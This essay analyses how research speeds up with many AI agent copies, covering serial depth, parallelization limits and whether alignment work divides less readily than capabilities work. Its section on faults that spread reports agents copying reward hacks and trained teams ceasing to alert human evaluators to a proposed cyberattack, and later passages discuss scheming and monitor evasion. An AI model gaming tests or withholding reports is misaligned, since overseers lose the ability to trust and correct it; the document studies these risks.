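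Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes teams of one to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks. According to Zarov and colleagues, scores rose with team size, with diminishing returns. One team of 100 had to translate mathematics into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agents had only messaging tools, yet about a dozen of them became sub-leads between the lead and the rest, each coordinating around seven agents. When building a knowledge base, agents running the same model kept a flat structure.

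Any λ between 0 and 1 would produce diminishing returns, so this result doesn't narrow the range much. Benchmark scores also don't measure the rate of progress, since the last ten points may be far harder to gain than the first ten. Estimating λ would require knowing how long teams of different sizes took to reach the same score. For example, if ten agents took 24 hours and 100 agents took eight, λ would be about 0.48.

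Anthropic also reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling of its pace of development. This is weak evidence about coordination, because the company considers Opus 5.5 far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers, so the bottleneck could be the skill of each copy.

#### The Navier–Stokes proof

The largest known team solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had asked for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents proved that it can. Under a smooth external force, the speed of a fluid that starts at rest can grow without limit in a finite time.

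The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They reached the result about 88 hours after the first agent started, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

Before the agents began, OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth while others tried to prove the opposite. Agents could send messages only within their own group. Later, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

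This arrangement needed far fewer links than a fully connected team. Ten thousand agents have about 50 million possible links, while all the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. Even if every message had gone between a different pair of agents, they would have covered only about 5% of those links. The agents wrote an average of about 48,000 tokens per message sent.

Summaries were also unavoidable because the agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which would take a single agent about 100 days to read at the speed Zarov and colleagues assume.

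The result shows that 10,000 agents can work on one hard problem without coordination bringing them to a halt. It can't show how much the last 9,000 of them contributed, because OpenAI did not try the problem with a single agent. Assumptions about λ give very different answers to how long one agent would have taken:

- At λ = 0, it would have taken the same 88 hours.
- At λ = 0.4, it would have taken about five months.
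- At λ = 0.7, it would have taken more than six years.

Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a similar problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Comparing that time with the Navier–Stokes time doesn't show what another 9,900 agents add, because OpenAI had included the Euler problem among a set of easier problems. The Navier–Stokes agents also received the Euler solution, and OpenAI switched them to a better version of the model partway through.

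The case may also overstate the benefits of large teams because OpenAI started on several problems at once and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result made that problem look most promising. A proof is also unusually easy to check once it is in Lean, so people have much less to review than they would in other research.

### Faults that spread through a team

Communication that lets agents share useful findings can also spread bad habits. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Sumer Vaid studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another, for instance by passing a test without doing the task it was meant to check. Newsroom America reports that 94% of agents broke the rules after seeing another agent's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work.

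This result complicates the case for shared logs and open records, which reduce duplicated work but also expose more agents to each shortcut. Review also becomes harder when a shortcut spreads. A reviewer can discard a false result invented by one copy in a thousand, but if hundreds adopt the same trick, their agreement could look like confirmation.

Large teams can also suffer from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member to assume that someone else will deal with a problem. John Darley and Bibb Latané documented this tendency among human bystanders in 1968, as Zarov and colleagues note.

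Zarov and colleagues observed an extreme form of this among agents. In one scenario, eight agents share an air supply that lasts only if two of them leave in time. Teams from every earlier stage of training solved the problem, but 2 of 30 teams from the final stage ran out of air. Those two teams drew lots, and most of the agents chosen declined to go. One offered to leave if the group agreed, but the group never decided and it stayed. Six or seven of the eight agents were still there when the air ran out.

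Training for teamwork may also make agents less likely to tell people about problems. In a scenario where other agents proposed a cyberattack, none of the trained agents joined in at any stage, but the share of runs in which at least one agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% early in training to zero. The researchers suspect this is because training rewarded the team's results but never reports to outsiders, though they did not test this. A company with such a team would have to look for problems itself, and each added copy would give it more work to inspect.

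## Steps that must happen in order, and the limit they set

Some research would take a long time even if copies never duplicated work and spent no time coordinating. In most projects, some steps can start only after others have finished. The longest chain of dependent steps, called the project's serial depth, sets the minimum time the project takes, however many copies work on it.

Suppose a company is looking for a better way to train its models, and each copy has enough chips for one training run at a time.

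| Stage | Steps | Days per step | Copy-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read earlier results and choose candidates | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Test the candidates in small runs | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Compare the results and pick the best | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Test variants of the best candidate | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Confirm the result in a larger run | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Write up the method | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total work is 100 copy-days, and the longest chain is 2 + 2 + 1 + 3 + 6 + 1 = 15 days. One copy therefore takes 100 days. Ten copies take 19 days, because they need three rounds to test the 30 candidates. Thirty or more copies take 15 days, the length of the longest chain.

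Any such project with total work W, longest chain D and N copies takes at least W/N and at least D. It takes at most W/N + D if no copy sits idle while a step is ready to start. Since the time can't fall below D, the speedup over one copy can't exceed W/D, which is 6.7 here. Amdahl's law gives the same kind of limit for work that splits into one serial part and one perfectly divisible part.

A company with a million copies could run 33,000 of these projects at once and finish them all in 15 days. But if each project has to start from the result of the one before, it could finish only 24 in a year.

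### Serial depth in AI research

Training itself is sequential. A model's weights change in many small updates, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Extra chips can let each update use more data, but they can't carry out the thousandth update before the 999th. Trammell points out that more compute lets a company run more experiments at once, while shortening each experiment takes better technology, such as faster chips.

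Researchers also use earlier results to design experiments. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that it is hard to improve the mix of training data if each test of a change takes several days. At three days per test, researchers can test only about 120 changes a year if each change builds on the last.

A company could try to avoid the wait by running the later experiments before it knows the earlier results. Suppose each round has ten options, and the winner determines which ten to try next. Three rounds in sequence take 30 runs. Running all three at once takes 1,000 runs, one for every possible path, and running six at once takes a million. With this method, increasing the number of copies from 1,000 to a million only doubles the speed, whereas N^λ with λ = 0.6 predicts a 63-fold gain.

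Trammell gives an extreme example of the same problem. If each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Just storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Trying several approaches at once makes most sense when each attempt is cheap. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) modelled this choice for the US Air Force, building on the finding that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. In the example above, extra copies could find a better method by testing more than 30 candidates, but they wouldn't find it any sooner.

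#### What shortens the chain

In the example, copies spend four of the 15 days thinking and the other 11 waiting for training runs. The table shows how three changes would affect the shortest possible time.

| Change | Shortest time in days |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Copies think 30 times as fast | 11.1 |
| The confirming run takes a quarter of the time | 10.5 |
| Chips run twice as fast, for copies and training runs alike | 7.5 |
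| All three | 3.3 |

Faster thinking alone helps little because the runs still take 11 days. A company with more copies than it can use should still run fewer of them at higher speed, which is possible because chips can answer each request sooner when they handle fewer at once. Reliably predicting a run's result would help more, since it would remove that run from the chain.

The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested smaller experiments, better experimental design and more work on improvements that don't need large runs, such as scaffolding. They expected the 900-fold increase in labour in their scenario to make progress perhaps 2 to 20 times as fast, far less than the 230 times calculated earlier, which assumed no waiting for experiments.

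Smaller experiments can mislead, however, because some methods give large gains only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a method multiplies training efficiency by 1.1 in small runs and by 4 in runs 100,000 times larger. A company that tested it only in small runs might drop it. Davidson expects this problem to slow an intelligence explosion only slightly, but that conclusion rests on a guess about how AI companies measure algorithmic progress, and even if it is right, the large runs still take just as long.

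Researchers can also redesign the work so that fewer steps depend on earlier ones. Recurrent networks, which most language models used before 2017, process text one word after another. Transformers, which replaced them, can process all the words of a training passage at once. Extra chips would not have let a recurrent network do this, so researchers had to develop a new architecture.

### A limit on useful copies

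Trammell builds a growth model around such improvements in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). In this model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer: the raw research input, or the parallelization technology that lets researchers divide their work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. In symbols,

useful effort = min(R, P)

R is the raw input and P is the most that current methods can use. Trammell's example of parallelization technology is Anthropic's development of agent teams, which lets one project use more compute at once.

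The standard form, R^λ, has no such limit. The table compares it with a version that replaces R with min(R, P). It assumes that λ is 0.6, the company starts with 1,000 researchers, and its methods can use at most 100,000 copies, a limit invented for illustration.

| Copies | Speed-up without a limit | Speed-up with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 63 | 16 |
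| 1,000,000,000 | 4,000 | 16 |

The two versions agree until the company reaches the limit. Trammell thinks technological progress has usually depended more on the supply of researchers than on the ability to use them in parallel. If so, the historical estimates of λ are based on research that was below the limit and can't be used to locate it.

Growth models published since then still use the unlimited form. In Tadepalli's model, the limit set by human-only tasks rises quickly as AI learns to do more tasks. At the baseline values, the limit is more than 100,000 times human output when AI can do 99% of the tasks, and it disappears when AI can do them all, whereas Trammell's limit remains.

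Trammell expects that replacing people with copies could at first produce a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, because copies may be much easier to coordinate. Better communication would not make training runs faster, so a company that solved its coordination problems could still have to wait for experiments.

### Whether progress still accelerates

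In an automated laboratory, better software increases the number of copies, so what happens next depends on how quickly the limit rises too. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The limit then makes no difference, and the standard model's prediction stands.
2. It improves more slowly than research input grows but faster than the technological frontier advances. Progress still explodes, but more slowly.
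3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Forethought's equations can illustrate these cases. Suppose the number of copies has reached the limit, and each doubling of software raises the limit by φ (phi) doublings. The number of useful copies is then proportional to S^φ instead of S, so each doubling of software takes 2^(β − λαφ) times as long as the last. The table uses Forethought's median values, λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

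| φ | Length of the next doubling relative to the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.97 | Accelerates as in the standard model (case 1) |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | Accelerates more slowly (case 2) |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | Grows at a constant rate (case 3) |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | Slows down |

The small difference between 0.97 and 0.99 accumulates over repeated doublings. At φ = 0.9, software has to double 50 times, instead of 20, before the pace of progress doubles.

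In these equations, progress accelerates only if φ is above 1/r, where r is the returns to research effort. At Forethought's median r of 1.2, each doubling of software must raise the limit by at least 78%. At an r of 2.4, a rise of 34% is enough. Better parallelization technology can't produce an explosion when r is below 1, because the supply of copies is then too small to sustain one anyway. Trammell concludes that if algorithms have historically improved more slowly than research input has grown, research with fixed compute won't explode in the new model either.

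The model shows that estimates of r, the main evidence for an intelligence explosion, are not enough on their own. It doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely, because nobody has measured φ, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied the question.

It is also less informative about when AI will automate research than about what happens afterwards. Until research is automated, the number of researchers grows fairly slowly, so people have time to adapt their methods for using them.

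### Better and faster researchers

A company can get around a limit on the number of useful copies by making each copy better. Better research taste reduces the number of steps that must happen in order, which extra copies can't do. In the earlier example of speeding up a training program, one copy made 100 attempts in a row, each cutting the running time by 2%. A copy with better taste that cut it by 4% per attempt would get as far in about 50 attempts.

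Trammell accepts that AI could speed up research in this way, and adds that AI models, unlike human researchers, presumably won't leave a company to start competitors. In some growth models, this would help technological progress a great deal. But most models of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, rely mainly on a growing number of researchers.

How far Trammell's criticism applies to those models depends on what they count as a researcher. Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's model, estimates that doubling the quality of algorithms is worth about two doublings of parallel labour if the gains include smarter AI as well as cheaper and faster AI. On that estimate, much of the growth in "copies" is growth in ability.

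Defenders of the standard model can argue that its two simplifications roughly cancel out. Suppose that a modest improvement in ability speeds up progress 1.5 times, as much as tripling the number of copies would. Ten such improvements make progress 58 times as fast, and the standard model treats them as a 59,000-fold increase in copies. That many identical copies seem unlikely to speed up progress 58 times, but ten improvements in ability might. This defence is reasonable if ability keeps improving and each improvement helps as much as the last, but it doesn't apply to a forecast in which a company only runs more copies of the same AI model.

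Faster thinking only partly avoids this limit. In Davidson's example of workers who think 10 billion times as fast, compute would be the only constraint, and more labour wouldn't help.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) reports a much milder version of this at OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. This could be because experiments take most of the time, but a shortage of chips could also explain it. The extra tokens may also have made each experiment more informative, or gone to other work.

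Naam goes further than Trammell and argues that more agents mainly add speed, because the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem made at least one such breakthrough, though it isn't clear how much their number mattered.

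### Two tests on the NanoGPT speedrun

Trammell proposes measuring parallelizability with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Together they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

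#### Adding agents for a fixed time

Researchers could measure the current limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same program to improve in the same amount of time, and finding the point where extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the limit.

The test has to separate λ from the difficulty exponent β. A larger group gets further in the same time and so reaches harder problems, which makes the extra agents look less useful than they were. One way to avoid this is to compare how long each group takes to reach the same record.

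Nobody appears to have published this test. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a broader case for such experiments because experts disagree widely about how much a million AI researchers would speed up progress. In April 2026, METR knew of no public evidence from agents running at scale on a task like the speedrun.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a large experiment from the following month. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of minutes. They could change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the best result was 2,930 steps, 2% below the human record of 2,990. The experiment shows that agents can run many tests, but because it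 used only two agents, it can't show how much adding more would help.

Prime Intellect later ran 18 models on the speedrun for up to eight days each. That experiment compared models, so it doesn't provide a value for λ or a limit on how many agents are useful either.

#### Checking whether past improvements were separable

The other test would use the contest's history. If two improvements work equally well with or without each other, different researchers could have found them at the same time. If one helps only after the other is in place, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

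To test whether one change depends on another, a researcher would run the program with neither change, with each one alone and with both. Suppose change A alone makes training 1.1 times as fast and change B alone does nothing. If the two were separable, the combined speedup would be 1.1 × 1.0 = 1.1. If together they make training 1.3 times as fast, B depends on A.

The 77 records form 2,926 pairs, but a rough version of the test would need only 77 runs. It would add each improvement on its own to the original 45-minute program, then multiply the 77 speedups. A product far below 31 would mean that many improvements depended on earlier ones. At about 45 minutes per run, the test would take about 58 hours on one eight-chip machine, plus repeats to reduce noise. The result would need careful interpretation, because improvements that do the same job would push the product up, and some changes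 can't run without earlier ones.

This test also appears to be unpublished. METR instead classified the records by how original they were and where the ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3.0 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. A large group of copies could have tried all the published techniques at once, which suggests that much of the speedup didn't need a long chain of steps.

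But some of those techniques were not available at the start. One record made training 30% faster by adopting FlexAttention, a software tool that had just come out. Other records clearly built on earlier ones. For example, two changes depended on the program already having a cap on the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. One lowered the cap from 30 to 15, and later an AI system called Locus sped up a calculation that uses it.

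According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the best time in the NanoGPT speedrun stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by 20% in three months. An idea that made others possible could explain this, but so could the arrival of many new contributors.

The public record also leaves out failed attempts, so it doesn't show how much total work the progress took. METR (2026) found that reports of AI contributions to optimization more generally also favour successes and are hard to compare with human effort. Agents' training data may also have included the winning ideas, which would make a rerun of the contest look easier than the original.

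A speedrun also has much less serial depth than research on the largest models. At 1.43 minutes per run, one copy could do about 1,000 consecutive runs in a day. If a run takes a month, only 12 fit into a year. Even a well-designed speedrun test would therefore mostly measure duplication, coordination and whether ideas depend on one another. It would miss most of the delay from waiting for large training runs.

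## Whether alignment research divides into parallel tasks less readily

Long chains of dependent steps slow both fields down. If the chains are longer in alignment research, a company that adds a million copies to each field would speed up its capabilities work more, and its safety work would fall behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013; FAI means "friendly AI") that he expected safety work to be more serial. He thought developers could assemble an unsafe AI from many separate pieces, while a safe one would take more mathematics and insight. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* restates the reason, which is that insights in safety work probably build on one another more. Yudkowsky concluded that slow economic growth would be good news because it would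 leave more time for the serial work.

### Soares's argument

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, gave a fuller version in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Soares was answering researchers who say that their work advances capabilities but advances alignment more, and is therefore good on balance. The argument has four steps:

1. Aligning an AGI, an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, takes some work that many people can do at once and some that consists of long chains of steps.
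2. Extra people don't shorten the chains.
3. Once early AGI exists, only a handful of years will remain in which to finish them.
4. Calendar time is therefore the scarce resource, and research that uses it up does more harm than good, even if it completes a lot of the parallel work.

Soares illustrates this with a made-up case in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year chunks, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (Soares finds it more realistic to imagine 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of those sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can barely finish in time. If someone's work brings AGI forward by two years, researchers can't finish in time, even if that work also completes all 900 person-years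 that can be done in parallel.

The total work is 1,000 years and the longest chain is 25, so no team can be more than 40 times as fast as one researcher. Forty people can reach that limit if four take the long chunks and the other 36 each finish five short ones in 25 years. λ is 1 up to 40 people and 0 beyond that. A field of 400 people would finish no sooner than a field of 40, even though 90% of the work is parallel.

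The argument also depends on capabilities research being less serial than alignment research, which the toy case doesn't model. One reader of Soares's note asked whether there was a similar model for building AGI. If capabilities research also had a 26-year chain of serial work, finishing some of its parallel work would bring AGI no closer, and the harm Soares describes would not occur. It would occur if capabilities research had little serial work left, which the reader took Soares to believe.

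#### What makes work serial

Soares's clearest example of parallel work is studying how a finished model behaves. With good enough tools for looking inside it, many people could each examine something different and together learn how it thinks. His clearest example of serial work is finding the right concepts for describing minds and goals. Most alignment work falls between the two, and his rule of thumb is that work divides more easily the closer it stays to observing real systems.

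Conceptual work is slow partly for social reasons. Soares argues that a field often forms around slightly wrong ideas and teaches them to its students, some of whom then know enough to understand the problem and are young enough to find a new approach. Soares sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics, and thinks 25 years is fast for one cycle. A field that needs three cycles can't complete them in five years, however many people join it.

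One commenter noted that these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be unusually serial, and that engineering sped up a great deal in wartime. Another replied that huge numbers of engineers can work on a problem in parallel only after someone has worked out how to approach it, and that nobody had done this for alignment. People who think today's alignment methods mainly need refining will therefore expect a much smaller penalty than Soares does.

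### Twenty-five years in ten months

Soares's toy case is about human researchers. An AI copy that thinks 30 times as fast, the speed in Forethought's scenario, would do 25 years of serial thought in ten months. At 50 times, the speed in the slow-corporations thought experiment, it would take six months. The company needs only four such copies, one for each of the four long chunks.

This reply works best for the research that Soares considers most serial, because conceptual work involves a lot of thinking and few experiments. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith mentions this as one reason conceptual research might even be easier to automate than empirical research, though he is more worried about how anyone would judge the results.

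OpenAI's agents needed only days for the Navier–Stokes problem, which gives the reply some support. But mathematicians had already stated that problem exactly and a computer could check the answer, whereas the serial work Soares has in mind includes working out what the question is.

The ten-month estimate also holds only if the copy never has to wait for an experiment. The table shows how long the 25-year chain takes if part of it consists of experiments that run either at today's speed or four times as fast.

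| Share of the chain spent on experiments | Experiments at today's speed | Experiments four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |
| 20% | 5.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 12.9 years | 3.5 years |

Even if 95% of the chain is pure thought, it takes two years instead of ten months unless the experiments speed up too.

More thinking time may also not help if a field needs newcomers to escape its old ideas, because a copy that thinks for the equivalent of 25 years may spend them refining those ideas. A company can start a fresh copy at any time, but that copy has the same weights and learned from the same papers. A substantially different outlook may require a differently trained model. If training each one took four months, three rounds would take a year however fast the models think. However, a copy has no career invested in the old framework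 and might drop it more easily than a professor would. There is little evidence either way.

Capabilities researchers would have the same fast copies. Suppose their field has a 20-year chain left, five years shorter than the alignment chain. At 30 times the speed, the capabilities chain takes eight months and the alignment chain ten. Alignment still finishes last, but a two-month delay in capabilities research would now close the gap. This supports Carlsmith's view that restraint on capabilities remains extremely important after AI has taken over alignment research, since a short pause then gives researchers time for years' worth of thought.

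Capabilities research could also turn out to be the slower field. If a fifth of its chain consists of training runs at today's speed, the chain takes four and a half years, and a purely conceptual alignment chain finishes long before that. Once copies think this fast, the field that waits longer for experiments could finish later, even if its chain of ideas is shorter.

### A shortage of people who can lead

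Alignment research could have a larger parallelization penalty even if its tasks don't form long chains. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, argues that the main limit on running more of it in parallel is the number of people who can lead a research agenda. Two anecdotes support this. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, shrank partly because it couldn't hire or train enough research managers. MIRI had long since stopped hiring, but took on five people at once when one new lead joined.

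Leads are scarce partly because alignment has little "ground truth" they can use to correct their mistakes. A lead needs a view of how AI could go wrong and how the research would prevent it, and has to revise that view whenever the technology changes. Kidd thinks it is much easier to train or hire people who can contribute to someone else's agenda. If 20 leads can each direct five contributors, the field can use 100 contributors, and another 900 would add nothing. Estimating λ from the number of contributors would then show a severe penalty caused by a shortage of people with the skill to lead.

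AI copies that can only contribute to a research agenda will have to wait for direction from the same few people who can lead one. This shortage of leads will end once one copy can lead an agenda well, because the company can then run a thousand of them.

Extra leads may not bring an answer much sooner if each one starts a new agenda instead of speeding up an old one. Suppose every agenda would succeed after 20 to 40 years, with all times in that range equally likely. On average, one lead would take 30 years, the quickest of ten about 22, and the quickest of 1,000 about 20. Going from one lead to ten then gives a λ of only 0.14. Adding many leads would help far more if a few agendas could succeed within a year or two.

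Having more leads also helps if most agendas fail. If each agenda has an independent 10% chance of working, ten leads pursuing different agendas have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Kidd wants alignment research to become more parallel partly for this reason, with agendas that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that progress in alignment research depends on building institutional capacity, which structural barriers hold back. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months because they assume that alignment research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable. The paper rejects this assumption. If it is right, neither more copies nor faster ones would help much until people had built that capacity.

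### Weak feedback on each piece

To divide a project among copies, a company has to be able to tell which pieces came back right. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can judge it:

- Some research has a number that should improve, such as a model's error in predicting text.
- In ordinary science, experiments and mathematics settle most disputes sooner or later.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement.

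Capabilities research has many numbers to improve. Alignment research has some, such as how often a model flatters its users, and a good deal of ordinary science, but it includes more of the third kind of research than capabilities work does. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that capabilities research has a final test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is whether a company's AI brings in revenue. The final test for alignment is human judgement, which may be wrong.

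Weak tests do the most damage when many copies propose fixes at once, and past a certain point, adding copies makes the chosen fix worse. Suppose one proposed fix in 1,000 is worthless but exploits a flaw in the tests and gets the top score. A company that tries ten fixes and keeps the best-scoring one will pick a worthless fix about 1% of the time. With 1,000 fixes, it will pick a worthless one 63% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always.

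In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute expect a similar effect from training. They point out that agents trained to win human approval will tend to make mistakes that reviewers don't notice. Some of these mistakes may also look nothing like human ones. For example, an agent might give a file a name that reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

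Capabilities research has some of these problems too, which reassures Carlsmith because companies have strong commercial reasons to solve them. But a company may not get a second attempt if a flaw leads it to trust a dangerous model, whereas it can try again after a flaw ruins a training run.

### One judgement from many results

Safety research eventually has to produce a single judgment about whether a particular model is safe enough to use. Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment and define it as an estimate of the probability that the next generation of agents is not scheming. Copies can do the underlying studies in parallel, but someone then has to combine the results, which is hard because the studies can all be wrong for the same reason.

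Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Some invented numbers show how much the shared theory matters. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and then all ten studies find no scheming. Each study would always find none if the model were honest, and would miss a scheming model half the time.

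If the studies are independent, a scheming model had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing them all, and the probability that the model is scheming falls to 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the studies would find nothing even if the model were scheming, the probability is about 9%. Another 10,000 studies based on the same theory would leave it there. One piece of work that raised confidence in the theory from 90% to 99% would lower the probability to about 1%.

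Combining results is therefore a different kind of bottleneck from merging code. More copies produce more studies, but the assessment improves only if someone notices what those studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of shared error: agents have the same weights and training, human reviewers have the same biases, and studies use the same methods and assumptions. Some links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique. Others connect whole groups of papers even when no two look related. The links can also change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, all the studies that had ruled this out fail together.

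A larger volume of research makes such links harder to find. The company could ask an agent to pick out a few key papers, but then it has to trust the agent's choice. It could also break the assessment into smaller questions and have people check those, but existing methods for doing this mostly assume that the answers are easy to recombine. Debate, for instance, has two AI systems argue in front of a judge and breaks a claim into the steps of a logical argument. The parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that handles them satisfactorily.

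They suggest one remedy, so far untested, that would suit a laboratory full of copies. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much the new studies had preserved. Human reviewers would have far less to read and fewer hidden links to find.

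The assessments also have to happen in order. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each generation of agents helps show that the next one is safe, and the company needs that result before it can let the new agents assess their successors. More copies can shorten each round, but the rounds can't run in parallel, and a mistake in an early round undermines all the later ones.

How much this slows alignment research depends on how hard the final judgement is. Carlsmith agrees that this judgement is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. But Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that companies can build AI that safely does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Carlsmith assumes that stronger AI will require more conceptual work,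 and hopes that the automated researchers will do much of it.

### Reasons to expect no larger penalty

Much of alignment research divides very well into parallel tasks. A thousand copies can each try to provoke a different kind of bad behaviour from the same model without waiting for one another. Carlsmith imagines huge sets of automated tests that show how a model behaves in a wide range of situations, with other copies looking for patterns in the results. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could expand similarly once researchers have a method that works, because different copies can examine different parts of the network.

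Alignment experiments also often need less compute than capabilities experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated alignment researchers in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* and allowed each method about 30 minutes of training on one chip. At that length, 1,000 consecutive experiments take three weeks. If each run took a day, they would take 2.7 years. Small experiments therefore reduce the delay from serial steps as well as the shortage of chips. Carlsmith notes, however, that if ordinary pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, turned out to produce scheming models, alignment researchers would have to experiment with pre-training itself, and the compute they need could rise quickly.

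Capabilities research also has serial steps, such as full-sized training runs and the invention of the transformer. Carlsmith points out that besides trying things until a metric improves, capabilities researchers have to interpret results, form hypotheses and choose between experiments, much like other scientists.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay found it more convincing that serial steps limit progress in computer chips than that they limit safety research. The commenter argued that chip research already had all the money it could use, while safety research did not. If λ falls as teams grow, alignment research could gain more than capabilities research from the next tenfold increase in team size because it starts smaller, even if it divides less well at any given size.

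Good institutions can also make work that seems serial more parallel. Another commenter gave the example of peer review, which they thought had helped mathematicians explore new areas quite quickly. Peer review lets people build on a result without redoing it, so they spend less effort on coordination, but they still have to wait for the result.

Another objection is that the 25-year chains may be unnecessary. One reply to Soares distinguishes a full theory of alignment from a rough craft that works for the next generation of models. If each generation of aligned AI can improve the craft in time for the next, safety research stays ahead without ever finishing the theory. The plan depends on companies holding back any model that the craft can't yet handle. It also replaces four very long chains with many short ones, each ending in the kind of safety judgement that Bowkis and colleagues find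 difficult.

Researchers also can't always tell beforehand which problems are serial. Another reader pointed out that researchers may need the results of parallel work to learn where to direct their effort. Many copies could then help the conceptual work indirectly by showing which concepts are worth years of thought.

### Sorting the work in each field

The two tables list kinds of work from most to least easily divided. There are no measurements of this, so the order is a judgement based on these arguments and on how the tasks work.

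**Alignment research**

| Kind of work | How well it divides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (deliberately provoking bad behaviour) and behavioural tests | Very well | Each test is separate, and a failure found by one copy counts whatever the others find |
| Data and training methods for known, measurable failures | Well | Runs are short and have scores, although later methods build on earlier ones |
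| Interpretability of separate components | Well, once a method exists | Copies can study different parts, but finding the method is serial |
| Monitors and other safeguards against a misbehaving model | Moderately | Attackers and defenders have to respond to each other in turn |
| New concepts and theories of how AI could go wrong | Badly | Each idea depends on earlier ones, and there are few tests to choose between them |
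| The overall safety assessment | Very badly | One judgement depends on all the other results and on the errors they share |

**Capabilities research**

| Kind of work | How well it divides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trying many settings in small training runs | Very well | Copies can run every setting on the list at once |
| Producing training data and practice tasks | Well | Copies can make and check most items separately |
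| Making code run faster | Well | Automatic tests measure speed and correctness, although edits can clash |
| Scaffolding for agents | Moderately | Tests need no large training run, but the parts affect one another |
| New architectures and training methods | Badly | Ideas build on one another, and small runs can mislead |
| Full-sized training runs | Very badly | Each update to the weights needs the previous one, and later designs depend on the result |

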